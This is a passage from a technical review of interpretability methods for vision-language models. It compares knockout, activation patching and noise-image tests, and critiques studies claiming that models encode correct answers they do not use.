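When the model names an object, its answer follows the image positions and not the text positions, so it normally reads the object directly from the image. Yet blocking that path (knockout) doesn't reduce accuracy, because the text positions also contain the object's identity. That information normally has no effect on the answer, but it is enough to produce it when the direct path is blocked. A researcher who used only knockout would correctly conclude that the direct path is unnecessary, but might wrongly infer that the model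 doesn't use it.

In the tests with shapes, blocking either path alone left object-naming accuracy at 100 per cent. Removing one part at a time misses information that is duplicated inside a model, just as it misses information that appears in both the image and the text.

The shapes tasks also provide a real counterpart to the two invented systems. In all three tasks, the model scored 100 per cent with the image and 24 to 25 per cent without it. Judged by accuracy, the model relies on the image equally for naming objects and for identifying their relative positions. Patching shows that the object's name comes directly from the image positions, while the answer about relative position comes through the text.

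The conflict between the earlier knockout studies may have a similar explanation. Neo and colleagues asked the model to identify objects, while most question types in the other study concerned relations, comparisons or a choice between two named options. Salazar and colleagues found that adding a list of permitted answers shifted object naming towards the text route, even though accuracy hardly changed. Rewording the prompt without changing the task or the format did not. A route found on a multiple-choice benchmark may therefore not be the one the model uses when it describes a picture freely.

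How the information reaches the last position remains uncertain. For relative positions in photographs, blocking the path from image to text lowered performance by 34.9 points, but blocking the next step, from text to the last position, lowered it by only 1.5. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the information passes through special formatting tokens, which they left unblocked, or that the model switches to the direct path. They didn't test which explanation is correct.

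### Readable answers that have no effect

Other studies test whether information an observer can read in a model's states affects its answers. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, examined 200 errors on POPE, the yes/no test about objects in photographs, in each of LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. In 68.5 to 91 per cent of the errors, the logit lens ranked the correct answer first in at least one middle layer. Patching the states of those layers almost never corrected the error. At any single position and layer, it succeeded in 0 of 50, 0 of 44 and at most 1 of 50 cases. Zhang concludes that the models encode the correct answer but don't use it.

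Neither half of this conclusion is secure. Of the 200 questions LLaVA got wrong, it answered "no" to 148, and in all of those some middle layer favoured "yes". It answered "yes" to the other 52, and the overall rate of 74.5 per cent implies that a middle layer favoured "no" in only about one of them. The pattern would be nearly the same if the middle layers favoured "yes" for every photograph, in which case their answer would carry no information about the photograph.

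Another result in the study fits this explanation. Adding a middle layer's prediction to LLaVA's final scores corrected 122 of 142 wrong "no" answers and none of 51 wrong "yes" answers, a pattern that a general push towards "yes" would also produce.

The patching test has a separate problem. Each replacement state came from a question that the model had answered correctly, but whose correct answer was the opposite of the correct answer to the question being patched. If the model wrongly answered "no", the replacement came from a question whose correct answer was "no". Inserting it was unlikely to change the answer to "yes", so the design almost guaranteed that there would be few corrections. Their near-absence is therefore little evidence about whether the model's own "yes" signal had any effect.

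The study also patched individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention. It reports 12,600 of these runs for Qwen, but the factors it lists (21 layers, 3 positions, 32 heads and 50 pairs) multiply to 100,800. Patching one head in InternVL3 corrected 26 per cent of errors, and 32 per cent in a second sample. Inserting random noise of the same size instead corrected 14 per cent, and inserting zeros corrected 10 per cent, so at least some of the effect probably comes from disturbing the model rather than from the content of the inserted state.

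Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*. They blur or darken a photograph until the model's answer becomes wrong, then replace the image states in one layer with those from the clean photograph. The inserted states come from a run with the correct answer, so a failed repair is informative. The repair works in early layers and stops working at a depth that differs between models. In the five models they checked, probes and the logit lens could still read the states after that point. This is better evidence that readable information needn't affect the answer.

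The timing also fits the text route. Once the model has moved the relevant content to the text positions, it is too late to correct the image positions. In between, there can be layers where restoring either the image states or the text states is enough, which Bhutani and colleagues call a redundancy band.

It is harder to establish that information in an image encoder is present but unused. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) used the encoders of six models to train probes that distinguish altered images from originals. The probes detected the alterations, but the models' top answer changed on only 2 to 11 per cent of the same examples. However, the study had selected these examples for their low sensitivity to the image, and many alterations shouldn't change the answer. For example, a model should still recognise a dog in a slightly noisy photograph. A stronger test would alter the detail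 that the correct answer depends on.

### Faults of the interventions

Interventions inside a model face the same objection as masking the input, because they create states that the model never produces on its own. A knockout redistributes attention from the blocked positions to the others, so the model loses the image and also gives more weight to everything else. Neo and colleagues used an average image vector because it is roughly the same size as the vectors the model normally processes, but an average of thousands of photographs is still unusual in a position that would normally represent a specific object, such as a dog.

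Patching combines internal states that occur naturally on their own but not together. When the image positions contain a circle and the text positions a square, the model's answer shows which positions determine the output when the two conflict. This is good evidence of the main route, especially when patching the text positions has no effect in any layer. However, it doesn't fully rule out that the model also uses the text positions when the two agree.

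Ay and Polani caution more generally that a system's response to a disturbance may not reveal how information flows through it when undisturbed. Hydrologists can follow a river by adding a little dye because flows of water add up and a small addition barely disturbs them. Information flows don't add up this way, and with exclusive-or, for example, the effect of one input depends entirely on the other.

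Different interventions also don't always provide separate evidence. Inserting image states from a blurred photograph into a run on the clean one leaves blurred image states next to clean text states, and so does inserting clean text states into a run on the blurred photograph. Bhutani and colleagues point out that these are the same experiment, although the first looks like a test of whether the image states are necessary and the second like a test of whether the text states are sufficient.

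The agreement between patching and knockout depended on the model and the benchmark. The depths at which the two effects faded were within two layers of each other for LLaVA, and the comparison was inconclusive for Qwen2-VL. For Gemma 4 12B, the depths were 4.14 layers apart on MMBench but showed no separation on GQA.

How researchers score an answer can matter as much as the intervention. In the noise-image test with shapes, the model ranked the correct position first among the permitted answers every time, but the restoration score was only 0.08 because the model gave higher probabilities to words outside the list, such as "center". Testa and colleagues found a similar gap on temporal pairs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 77 per cent of the time when it replied with a letter, but only 43 per cent when they compared the probabilities of the full sentences. On pairs with the word "while", the figure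 was 13 per cent with the video and 12 per cent without it. The model apparently gave certain wordings higher probabilities whatever the video showed, so a knockout scored this way partly measures that bias.

Salazar and colleagues recommend using the three tests together: paired patching to find the usual route, knockout to see whether the model can do without it, and patching with a noise image to see whether the alternative is sufficient. Their results cover only answers of one or a few tokens, and they leave captions and multi-step reasoning to later work.
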